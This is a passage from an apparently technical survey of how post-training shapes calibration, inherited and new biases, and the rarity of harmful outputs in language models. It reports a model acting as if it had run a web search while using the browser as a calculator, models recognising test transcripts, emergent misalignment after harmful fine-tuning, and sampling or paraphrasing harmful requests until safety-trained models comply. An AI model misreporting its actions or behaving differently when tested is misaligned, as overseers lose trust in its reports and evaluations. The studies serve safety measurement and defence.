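Changing the prompt or the sampling method does not help much. Huang and colleagues tried five such methods, and none removed more than 8.3% of confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the confident right answers. Telling Qwen3-8B to say "I do not know" when unsure removed 75% of the errors, but also 35% of the right answers.

Their own repair caps the gap in DPO. It replaces $\beta\Delta$ in the loss with

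$$\min\left(\beta\Delta,\ M_0\,e^{-\gamma H/\ln|V|}\right),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the starting model's first token (a measure of how spread out its probabilities are), $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $M_0$ and $\gamma$ are constants. Once the gap reaches the cap, the pair no longer affects training. The cap is lower when the starting model is less certain.

After eight passes, the capped version made 35.3% fewer confident errors than standard DPO (1,559 compared with 2,409) and was more accurate (47.6% compared with 43.8%). After a single pass, the reduction in confident errors was only 2.4%. The starting model already made 1,615 confident errors, so the cap mainly stopped DPO from adding more. Adjusting the cap for uncertainty contributed little. In a test on 2,000 questions, standard DPO made 153 confident errors, the fixed cap 142 and the adjustable cap 138.

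Tan and colleagues leave the post-trained model unchanged and use the base model to score its confidence. The post-trained model generates an answer, and the confidence score is the average probability that the base model assigns to the answer's tokens when given the same question. This cut ECE by 56% on average. To avoid running two models, the team also trained a linear map from the post-trained model's final internal state to the base model's, which cut ECE by 50%. Both versions require access to the base model but no labelled answers.

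Luo and colleagues use the base model only to fit a single number, the temperature. Dividing the post-trained model's scores by this temperature makes the model less confident without changing its answers.

A different approach is to return to likelihood training. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) used examples from seven tasks to apply SFT to Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning. ECE fell sharply, whereas GRPO and DPO on the same data made confidence less reliable. For the generation tasks, they trained the model on its own correct solutions, which protected accuracy. GSM8K accuracy rose from 92.5% to 94.6%, but training on the dataset's original solutions instead lowered it to 83.1%.

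Xie and colleagues trained on the same tasks they tested, and some of their examples required the model to judge whether an answer was correct. This may explain why their findings differ from the Tülu 3 results, where SFT increased confident errors. Together, the two results suggest that likelihood training restores calibration on the kind of question it covers, but they give little reason to expect the effect to extend to other kinds.

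Ma and colleagues keep reinforcement learning but ask the model to state its confidence after its answer. They reward the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, basing the confidence reward partly on how many of the sampled attempts at the problem were correct. Average accuracy matched that of ordinary GRPO.

| Repair | Tested on | ECE without | ECE with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped DPO, eight passes | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.391 | 0.332 |
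| Confidence from the base model | Three models, five datasets | 0.370 | 0.164 |
| Linear map to the base model | Three models, five datasets | 0.370 | 0.186 |
| Temperature fitted to the base model | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.029 |
| SFT after reinforcement learning | Qwen3-4B | 0.163 | 0.034 |
| Separate reward for confidence | Qwen3-8B | 0.435 | 0.128 |

The rows cannot be used to rank the methods because they differ in questions, confidence measures and baselines. Capped DPO is compared with standard DPO, and the separate reward is compared with the model before training. The small gain in the first row does show that a large cut in confident errors can leave overall calibration poor.

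### What survives post-training

A single temperature removes most of the calibration error in Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that post-training mainly scaled up the model's log-odds, since no simple function of the post-trained model could recover the base model's uncertainty if it had been erased. Suppose the top answers to two questions lead their only rivals by 1 and 3 in log-odds, giving confidences of 73% and 95%. If post-training multiplies both leads by 2.5, the confidences become 92% and 99.9%. The first answer is still less certain than the second, and dividing the leads by 2.5 restores the original confidences.

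The linear map is also evidence that information about uncertainty survives inside the model even when its output probabilities no longer reflect it. Tan and colleagues found that the map worked about as well on datasets it had not been trained on, so it was not simply learning how hard each dataset was. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a model's internal states to tell whether its confident answers were right, and these worked about as well after ten passes of DPO as before. In the case of overconfidence, post-training is therefore closer to a thin layer over an unchanged core than to a full overwrite.

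But the recovery is incomplete. Among answers that post-trained Mistral-7B gave with at least 95% confidence, discarding the 20% that looked least certain raised accuracy only from 74.6% to 77.7%. Confidence taken from the base model still had an ECE of about 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, another set of factual questions. A base model that is well calibrated on its own answers may still be poorly calibrated on another model's.

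The base model's confidence also reflects how likely pretraining made an answer, not whether the answer is true. If the corpus repeats a myth, the base model may give high confidence to the post-trained model's error. It will give low confidence to a correct answer that relies on a fact the model learned only in post-training.

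## Spurious associations and social bias

Qwen3-8B's confident claim that Saskatoon is the capital of Saskatchewan probably came from the pattern that a region's largest city is often its capital. This pattern is a spurious association, a feature that predicts the right answer in much of the training data but does not make it right. Many social stereotypes in language models are also spurious associations, as when a model guesses a person's job from their gender. Pretraining text contains many such associations, and post-training data add more.

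### How fine-tuning treats an inherited association

Consider a small classifier that judges whether the face in a photograph is old. Let $a$ be 1 for a wrinkled face and −1 for a smooth one, and let $g$ be 1 for a man and −1 for a woman. Most old faces in the pretraining data were men and most young ones were women, so the classifier learned

$$P(\text{old}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2a + g)}}.$$

It gives a smooth-faced man a 27% chance of being old, but a smooth-faced woman only 5%. Fine-tuning on a photograph with label $y$ (1 for old, 0 for young) changes the weight on gender by $\eta\,(y - P(\text{old}))\,g$, where η is the learning rate. The table is for the case where every old face has wrinkles and no young face does.

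| Fine-tuning photographs | Average change in the gender weight | What happens to the association |
|---|---|---|
| Old men and young women only | +0.047η | Reused and strengthened |
| Gender not visible ($g = 0$) | 0 | Ignored, so it survives |
| Equal numbers of all four groups | −0.111η | Gradually unlearned |

Removing every biased example from the fine-tuning data can therefore preserve the bias, because only counterexamples, in this case old women and young men, reduce the weight.

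### Planted biases in image models

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, tested whether a bias that an image classifier learns in pretraining remains after fine-tuning. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a large set of labelled images, and pretrained a model on the altered set. They then fine-tuned it on other image sets without the square. Adding the square to test images still caused mistakes, but fewer when fine-tuning could change the whole network than when it could change only the last layer. The number of dog photographs with the square made no clear difference to how strongly the bias transferred.

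Next, they added the square at random to fine-tuning images of every class, so that it no longer predicted the class. Training only the last layer on this debiased set did not fully remove the bias, but training all the layers did. More natural associations also survived fine-tuning. A model pretrained on images where people appeared beside dogs but never beside cats remained sensitive to people, even after all its layers were fine-tuned on images without any people.

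Wang and Russakovsky (2023) were more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They pretrained one model to classify gender and three control models to classify other attributes, such as whether a person wore a hat. They then fine-tuned all the layers of each model on 1,024 photographs to recognize 11 further attributes. For seven of these, the model pretrained on gender was no more biased than the most biased control. It was more biased for the other four, which included earrings and bags under the eyes. The choice of pretrained model stopped mattering with about 512 photographs for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

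Small changes to the fine-tuning data also had large effects. In one dataset, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, and a fine-tuned general-purpose model had a false-positive rate 46 points lower for women than for men. Raising the women's share to 30% cut the gap to 27 points without hurting performance. But the original fine-tuning data contained the same correlation, so some of the bias that disappeared may have come from that data rather than from pretraining.

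Wang and Russakovsky attribute the conflict between the two studies to frozen layers, and the debiased yellow-square experiment supports this explanation. The fine-tuning data also matters. When Salman and colleagues found that a bias survived full fine-tuning, the fine-tuning images either lacked the relevant feature or, in a test of gender and age, showed only women. To unlearn an association, a model seems to need both trainable weights and examples that contradict it.

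### Swapping instruction datasets between language models

Itzhak and colleagues studied cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. One example is anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects an estimate. To test for it, they asked a model what share of a budget to allocate, then asked again after mentioning 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two sets of answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. They measured 32 biases this way, 30 of them with 1,000 test cases each.

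Their swap used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets: Tulu-2, made of conversations, and Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. To save computation, they used LoRA and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

The random seed had some effect on bias. Some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another, and bias scores varied slightly more across seeds than MMLU scores did. Averaging over the three seeds partly recovered the bias pattern of the developers' own fine-tuned models, with correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

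The team then used the fine-tuned models' 32 scores to compare ways of grouping them. The silhouette score measures how well a grouping separates its members, with 1 for perfect separation and about 0 for none. It was 0.104 when they grouped models by pretrained model, 0.028 by instruction dataset and 0.014 at random. When they used more detailed scores, an algorithm that looked for two groups without labels sorted the models by pretrained model, with two exceptions. The result also held for publicly available versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, whose makers had fine-tuned all the weights, so LoRA alone cannot explain it.

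A silhouette score of 0.104 is still low. On average, two models with different pretraining were 12% further apart than two with the same pretraining. The corresponding figure for instruction datasets was 4%. Pretraining had the larger influence, but most of the variation had other causes.

The base models did not necessarily show these biases before fine-tuning. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, OLMo's score went from 0.04 before fine-tuning to −0.32 after it, while T5's went from −0.03 to 0.50. Swapping the instruction datasets left most OLMo versions negative and most T5 versions positive, so pretraining seems to have set the direction of a bias that became visible only after fine-tuning. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made both biases look new.

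### Covert and overt racial bias

A model can avoid insulting a group by name and still judge its members by how they write. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, measured such covert bias by giving models tweets in African American English (AAE) and translations into Standard American English (SAE). After each text, the model completed a phrase such as "He is". The association score for a trait $t$ is

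$$q(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(t\mid \text{AAE text}_i)}{p(t\mid \text{SAE text}_i)},$$

which is positive when the model links the trait more with AAE. For overt bias, the team replaced the tweets with explicit labels such as "Black" and "White".

Llama 3 8B linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with AAE, and neutral ones with SAE. The team trained it on Anthropic's public comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness using three preference methods: DPO, ORPO and RLOO. None of them changed the covert pattern much. Overt associations changed more. After DPO, the average overt trait score fell by 0.365, which lowers the probability ratio by about 31%, while the average covert score rose by 0.175, which raises it by about 19%. Because these averages mix flattering and insulting traits, they don't measure whether the associations became fairer. In every model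 the team plotted, the five traits most closely tied to Black people when race was named explicitly were unfavourable on average.

Covert job associations were just as persistent. When the African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE) texts differed in meaning, nearly every model linked AAE with less prestigious jobs. Training longer, using two other preference datasets and switching to Mistral made little difference.

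Running SFT before DPO shrank the average changes to 0.053 for covert traits and −0.032 for overt ones. Barnhart and colleagues conclude that SFT makes biases harder to change. But a base model trained directly with DPO also has to learn how to act as an assistant, which alone could move its associations further.

Covert bias probably survived because few preference pairs would reward a model for treating the two dialects alike. In this respect, the data resemble the photographs in which gender is not visible. The team also trained on about 75,000 examples translated into AAE. This strengthened the association between traits and AAE overall but did not remove the pattern, as one would expect if both responses in a pair use the same dialect. Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct, which had far more post-training, showed a flatter pattern but linked nearly every trait with SAE.

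### Gender-diverse identities

Ovalle, Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues (2025), in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, found larger changes in how models write about transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people. They gave 16 models sentence openings such as "Alex is genderfluid and", and another model classified the continuations as positive, neutral or negative. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the continuations were negative for gender-diverse identities than for binary ones.

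| Model | Base | SFT | DPO without SFT | SFT then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

SFT followed by DPO widened the gap in three models and left it unchanged in the fourth. DPO applied directly to the base model narrowed it in both Pythia models but more than doubled it in Llama 13B. Ovalle and colleagues also count Llama 7B as an improvement, although its gap fell by only 0.2 points, well within the margin of error. They suggest, but did not test, that SFT widened the gap because it trains the model only on the chosen responses, some of which contain stigmatizing material, without the rejected responses for contrast.

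The classifier counts a story as negative whether it demeans a person or describes discrimination against them. In one continuation after DPO, for example, a bigender person is afraid of being fired if her bosses find out. The shift towards tragic stories is still a bias, but it does not necessarily make the model's output more hostile.

A further test compared two versions of stigmatizing sentences, one about a gender-diverse group and one about a binary group, to see which version's probability DPO had raised more. With no bias, each version would see the larger increase half the time. The gender-diverse version did so in between 51% and 92% of comparisons, with the highest figure in Llama 13B after SFT and DPO. The correlation between these changes and the reference model's preferences was at most 0.21 and was negative in some Pythia models, so inherited stigma explains little of the change.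 Since all the sentences were stigmatizing, a general rise in the probability of words such as "transgender" could account for some of this result.

### Agreement with stereotypes

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained three Pythia models and Llama 7B on the same Anthropic comparisons and measured how often the models agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements about 24 demographic groups. Agreement rose from under 40% to over 80%, whether the final stage was PPO or DPO, and SFT caused most of the increase.

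Li and colleagues suspect that the models had become more agreeable in general, which would fit the rise in opinion sycophancy that Yang and colleagues measured during SFT. Asking about reversed stereotypes would help test this, because an agreeable model would accept those too. The same doubt applies to Li and colleagues' most encouraging result. The models failed to recognize immoral actions 57% of the time before training, 38% after PPO and 40% after DPO. But every action in the test was immoral, so a model could have improved just by answering yes more often.

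Toxicity barely changed overall. It rose slightly after SFT and fell again after PPO or DPO, probably because the chosen responses contained some toxic text but less than the rejected ones did. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, fell by an average of 25%.

All these studies used models with at most 13 billion parameters and mostly general preference data. They show that such data do not reliably correct social bias, but they provide less evidence about the effects of training against a specific bias.

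### Accidental cues in post-training data

Post-training can also create associations that pretraining did not. Developers assemble SFT data from many smaller datasets, each with its own style, and a model can learn to treat a dataset's style as a cue for the behaviour that dataset teaches. *Chunky Post-Training* traced several such cases in Tülu 3. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset, and the finished model sometimes wrote code in reply to formally worded questions unrelated to programming.

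To find these links, the researchers started with a bad response, searched the training data for the 1,000 most similar responses, and counted which features the corresponding prompts shared. For unwanted code, 831 of the 1,000 prompts were formal and elaborate.

A cue can also reduce accuracy. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets. About 65% of that dataset's responses use a Python algebra tool that Tülu 3 cannot run. When the researchers added LaTeX to other problems without changing their meaning, the model called the tool 50% more often and made up the tool's output, which was often wrong. Training with verifiable rewards on mathematics did not remove this behavior.

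Responses to some cues changed unpredictably during DPO and RLVR. These included short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian, code without an introduction after the words "Write a Python function", and a particular solution style after an elaborate story. The larger 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions also learned cues from the same data. The researchers suggest checking which features the DPO pairs favour, which would mean estimating the reward gap for each cue.

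A model can learn a spurious association from very little data. About 250 of the roughly 940,000 SFT examples correct false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the aeroplane. The model learned from these examples to deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Either removing them or adding questions with true premises reduced the error.

### Telling an inherited association from a new one

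The first step is to measure how much the cue changes the behaviour, rather than how common the behaviour is. If a model gives short answers to 70% of questions in Malay and 10% of the same questions in English, the cue's effect is 60 percentage points. Comparing this difference across checkpoints helps avoid mistaking a general change, such as shorter answers in every language, for an association.

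Testing the base model alone is not enough to identify the source of a bias. OLMo and T5 showed almost no belief bias before fine-tuning, yet the direction of the bias they later developed depended on the pretrained model. Changing one source of training data while keeping everything else the same is more informative. Tülu 3 often ends two-part mathematics answers with "I hope it is correct", and the phrase appears in 93% of the answers to such problems in its SFT data. When the researchers removed the phrase from the data and trained again, the model never used it, so pretraining alone was not enough to cause the habit.

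Even so, pretraining may have played a part. The most complete experiment would test all four combinations of pretraining and fine-tuning data with and without the association. If the model showed the association only when both datasets contained it, calling it either inherited or new would be misleading. Wang and Russakovsky came close to this design with image models by varying both the pretrained model and the correlation in the fine-tuning data.

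Some associations link a new cue to a behaviour the model already had. Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Earlier work traced this effect to features that were present before fine-tuning and represent a misaligned persona. The fine-tuning data determine when the persona appears.

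### Adding counterexamples during fine-tuning

Mixing ordinary safe examples into harmful fine-tuning data reduces emergent misalignment, but the misalignment returns when a prompt resembles the harmful data. *ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) attributes this return to a spurious association. In the mixed data, users who describe a medical situation always receive bad answers, so the model learns to respond to the situation instead of the request.

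Their remedy is to add counterexamples automatically. They copy safe examples and add opening sentences from the fine-tuning data that describe a user's situation. The safe answers don't change. These copies replace half of the safe examples, so the amount of training stays the same. They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B by putting a sentence about a security, legal or medical situation before general questions. The table shows how often the model gave misaligned answers.

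| Safe examples added | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Ordinary | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half repeated without a situation | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Half with everyday situations | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half with situations from the harmful data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Repeating safe examples did not help, which supports Mai and Kaczér's explanation. The result for everyday situations complicates that explanation, because these sentences came from ordinary conversations yet achieved about three quarters of the improvement over plain repetition. The model may have learned mainly that a description of a situation can come before any kind of request, whatever the subject.

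The method limits the harm but does not remove it. When asked directly for security, legal or medical advice, the model still gave misaligned answers at least 92.9% of the time. Mai and Kaczér intended this, because a company that fine-tunes models for customers may not know whether a dataset is harmful and does not want to block legitimate training. The method also covers only cues that appear in the fine-tuning prompts, and Mai and Kaczér tested it on only one model.

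### Blocking a direction in the weights

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, change the training updates instead of the data. Their method, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model normally with LoRA. For each weight matrix, it finds the single pattern that accounts for the largest part of the change, written $uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ are vectors of length 1. It then discards that model and starts again, removing the pattern from every gradient $g$:

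$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g,\, uv^\top\rangle\, uv^\top.$$

The method relies on the spurious factor pushing the weights in one consistent direction while the task pushes them in many. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues proved that, apart from sampling noise, the match between the pattern found and the true spurious direction is at least

$$1 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{r}}\cdot\frac{\text{strength of the task signal}}{\text{strength of the spurious signal}},$$

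where $r$ is the number of directions over which the task is spread. If the spurious signal is five times as strong and the task covers 16 directions, the match is at least 0.9 out of 1.

Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code made 4% of its coherent answers to general questions misaligned. GRASP reduced this to zero in 800 responses. The model still wrote insecure code on 92.3% of test prompts, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. For a smaller model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misalignment from 2.7% to 0.5%.

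Another test used right-leaning financial discussions from Reddit. On unrelated political questions, the probability of a right-leaning answer was 0.336 before fine-tuning, 0.473 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.397 with GRASP, so nearly half of the drift remained. Both kinds of fine-tuning made the model's financial answers worse, though GRASP lowered their quality less. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report scores of 1.69 out of 5 for the original model, 0.99 with GRASP and 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning.

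The guarantee fails when the task is simple or the spurious signal is weak. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues call this a strength, because the theory then doesn't imply that a spurious factor has been found. But the algorithm still removes the largest pattern, which could be the task itself. They advise developers to inspect the pattern before removing it, which requires some of the human judgement the method was meant to avoid.

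GRASP also leaves inherited associations alone by design, because the original model may need them for legitimate purposes. It could stop fine-tuning from strengthening a link between dialect and job prestige, but it would not weaken a link that pretraining had already created.

Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, try to deal with spurious associations from both pretraining and fine-tuning. Another language model first replaces the events in a reasoning problem, such as "husbands set the alarm", with random letters. The model being fine-tuned receives only the letters, during training and in later use, so associations with the original words can't affect its answers. Models of about 3 billion parameters trained this way on 100 examples did better on tests of causal and logical reasoning than larger models and models trained with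 ordinary SFT. The associations from pretraining presumably remain in the weights and would affect answers again if the original words were used. The method is also limited to problems in which the words should not matter, which rules out most of what people ask an assistant.

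## Why rare harmful behaviour is hard to remove

A few hundred test questions can reveal a social bias that affects most of a model's answers. A harmful behaviour that appears once in a million responses is much easier to miss. Developers may never see it in training or testing, but users will if the model answers billions of queries.

### Rare on average, rare on every prompt, or impossible

Suppose two models each show a harmful behaviour in one response per million on average. Model A shows it at that rate on every prompt, while model B always shows it on one prompt in a million and never on the others. Anyone who finds one of those prompts can make model B produce the behaviour at will. Making the behaviour impossible would require a probability of exactly zero on every prompt, which neither model has.

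The reweighting formula implies that reward optimization with a KL penalty can make a behaviour rarer but never impossible. If rewards lie within a range of width $R$, the odds of the behaviour on any prompt fall by a factor of at most $e^{R/\lambda}$. The behaviour becomes rare on every prompt only if training carries over to prompts it did not include. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes alignment as pushing undesirable responses into the tails of the output distribution.

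A harmful response that is rare with one wording of a request can be common with another, so a low rate on one wording is weak evidence about others. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had another model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to get around the target models' safety training. For one request, they estimated that Llama 3.1 8B would answer harmfully about once in eight million attempts, but 28% of the time with the worst of the 25 paraphrases.

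In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) treated a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component. They proved that if the two differ enough, some prompt makes the whole model behave like the ill-behaved component, however small that component's initial weight. Their experiments used separately fine-tuned models as stand-ins for the components, so it is still unclear how well a real model fits the mixture assumption.

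### The arithmetic of suppression

Suppose the starting model shows a behaviour in one response per million, and that behaviour always scores one point lower than anything else the model might write. The table shows how much of the behaviour remains at the exact optimum.

| λ | Rate falls by a factor of | Expected cases in a billion responses | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1 | 1,000 | Nearly 100% |
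| 0.5 | $e^2 \approx 7.4$ | 135 | Nearly 100% |
| 0.2 | $e^5 \approx 148$ | 7 | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ | 0.05 | 4% |

Suppressing an ordinary flaw by a factor of 148 would be a great success, since it would cut a 10% rate to less than 0.1%. The same suppression still leaves about seven cases of the rare behaviour per billion responses, and people query language models billions of times a day. Lowering λ to 0.1 would nearly remove the behaviour but could amplify errors in the reward.

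The training objective also only weakly favours removing the behaviour. Eliminating it would raise the average reward by only a millionth of a point, which ordinary noise in the reward would hide. The KL penalty would not prevent the removal, because the divergence would be only about 0.000001.

### The missing training signal

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using the responses it samples. If a behaviour has a probability of one in a million, the chance that 100,000 training samples contain it even once is

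$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 9.5\%.$$

In the other 90% of runs, no update is based on the behaviour itself, so any reduction has to come from generalization. For example, a model that learns to refuse many kinds of dangerous request may also refuse a kind it never encountered in training.

More precise gradients would not solve the problem. In the toy model from the earlier explanation of coverage collapse, the size of each update is proportional to how common a response already is. Consider a single prompt with one sound response that gets a reward of 1 and one harmful response that gets a reward of 0. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, halving a harmful rate of 10% takes about six updates. Halving a rate of one in a million takes about 500,000 updates, and reducing it by a factor of $e^5$ takes about 74 million. Real training can be much faster if it generalizes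 well, but it cannot be relied on to reach the optimum in the table above.

Developers can supply the signal if they know what to look for. They can write examples of the behaviour and use them as the rejected responses in DPO, which lowers their probability whether or not the model would have sampled them. They can also use adversarial training, which means searching for prompts that produce the behaviour and training on those. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that training on prompts found by one search method generally gives weak protection against prompts found by another. They also point out that a model may handle far more inputs in deployment than in training, so developers cannot rely on training to make a catastrophic behaviour rare enough if even one case would be unacceptable.

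### What clean tests can show

Testing runs into the same limit. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A clean record in $n$ tests therefore rules out only rates above about $3/n$, with 95% confidence.

| Tests without a failure | Highest rate not ruled out | Cases this would mean in a billion responses |
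|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 450 million | 1 in 150 million | 7 |

Suppose a base model shows a behaviour once in a million responses, and the post-trained version shows none in 100,000 tests. Post-training may have removed the behaviour, left it unchanged or made it up to 30 times more common. Ordinary sampling cannot show which of these happened when a behaviour is this rare.

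The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. To make tests more realistic, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. Realism matters partly because models can often tell when someone is testing them. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use. The share for simulated conversations was much closer to the real-use figure.

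Across 60 forecasts for three GPT-5-series models, predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But for GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although it usually did better where rates had changed by half or more. The largest error was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, which more samples would not fix.

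Williams and colleagues judged before release that they could detect new kinds of misalignment at rates of about 0.003% or more. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. It would have about a 10% chance of appearing.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Many safety tests sample one response per prompt, which mostly shows what a model usually does. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. They first had each model answer each request once, choosing the most likely token at every step, and then sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

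| Model | Requests with a harmful top answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column counts a request if even one of its 10,000 answers was judged harmful, so the figure for Llama 3.1 8B does not mean that the model is unsafe 74% of the time. The test is also very sensitive to mistakes by the language model that judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would be counted even for a perfectly safe model. The result for OLMo 3 suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, since an error rate of about two in 100,000 would be enough to produce its 17.9%. Unless the judge made more mistakes on Llama 3.1 8B's answers, they could explain only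 a small part of that model's 74%.

These results show that safety training often leaves harmful answers possible. Angell and colleagues did not test the corresponding base models, so their results don't measure how much the training suppressed those answers.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A test can provide information about rare failures even if none occur during it. Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere developed a method for this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each query, they measure the elicitation probability $p_i$, the chance that a response shows the behaviour. They then track how the largest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases.

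The method first converts each probability to a score, $\psi_i = -\ln(-\ln p_i)$, which rises with $p_i$. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow

$$\ln P(\psi_i > \psi) \approx a\psi + b,$$

where the slope $a$ is negative. The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. The largest score to expect among $n$ queries is roughly the one that a fraction $1/n$ of queries exceed. Setting the left side to $\ln(1/n)$ gives

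$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}},$$

where $Q_p(n)$ is the same forecast expressed as a probability. (The paper prints a minus sign before $b$, but its preceding equation implies a plus.) It follows that $-\ln Q_p(n)$ shrinks as a power of $n$.

For example, suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a one in a million chance of eliciting the harmful behaviour, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The values of $-\ln p$ are 13.8 and 9.2, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplies $-\ln p$ by two thirds. Two more tenfold increases would bring it to 4.1. The worst of 100,000 queries is therefore forecast to elicit the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, even though a test that sampled one response to each of the 1,000 queries would very probably have found nothing.

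Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models. The comparison method fitted a log-normal distribution to all the elicitation probabilities instead of extrapolating from the highest ones. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

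| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response, forecast from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The extreme-value forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The extreme-value method was too optimistic in 34% of cases, and the log-normal method in 72%.

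The last row of the table shows how risk can build up even when no single query is especially dangerous. If each of 500,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful response is 99.3%.

Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a model can calculate directly. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 whole responses per query and checked them for a key word. The average error was only 0.17, but that many samples can measure only fairly common behaviour. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as later ones. If a behaviour depends on a feature that no test query contains, the highest scores do not reflect it.

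*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes a model to make its worst failures easier to forecast with this method.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Forecasting extrapolates from one set of queries to a larger one, while low-probability estimation tries to estimate the probability of a rare event directly, using fewer samples than it would take to see one. Wu and Hilton introduced the problem for language models in 2024. They tried to estimate how often a particular token would be the top prediction of transformers with one to four layers, given random inputs. The true probabilities, which they found from about four billion samples, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

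The more accurate of their two approaches was importance sampling, which samples from a different distribution, $q$, in which the event is more common, and then corrects for the change. Later work applies the same idea to a model's responses:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,g(y_i), \qquad y_i \sim q(\cdot\mid x),$$

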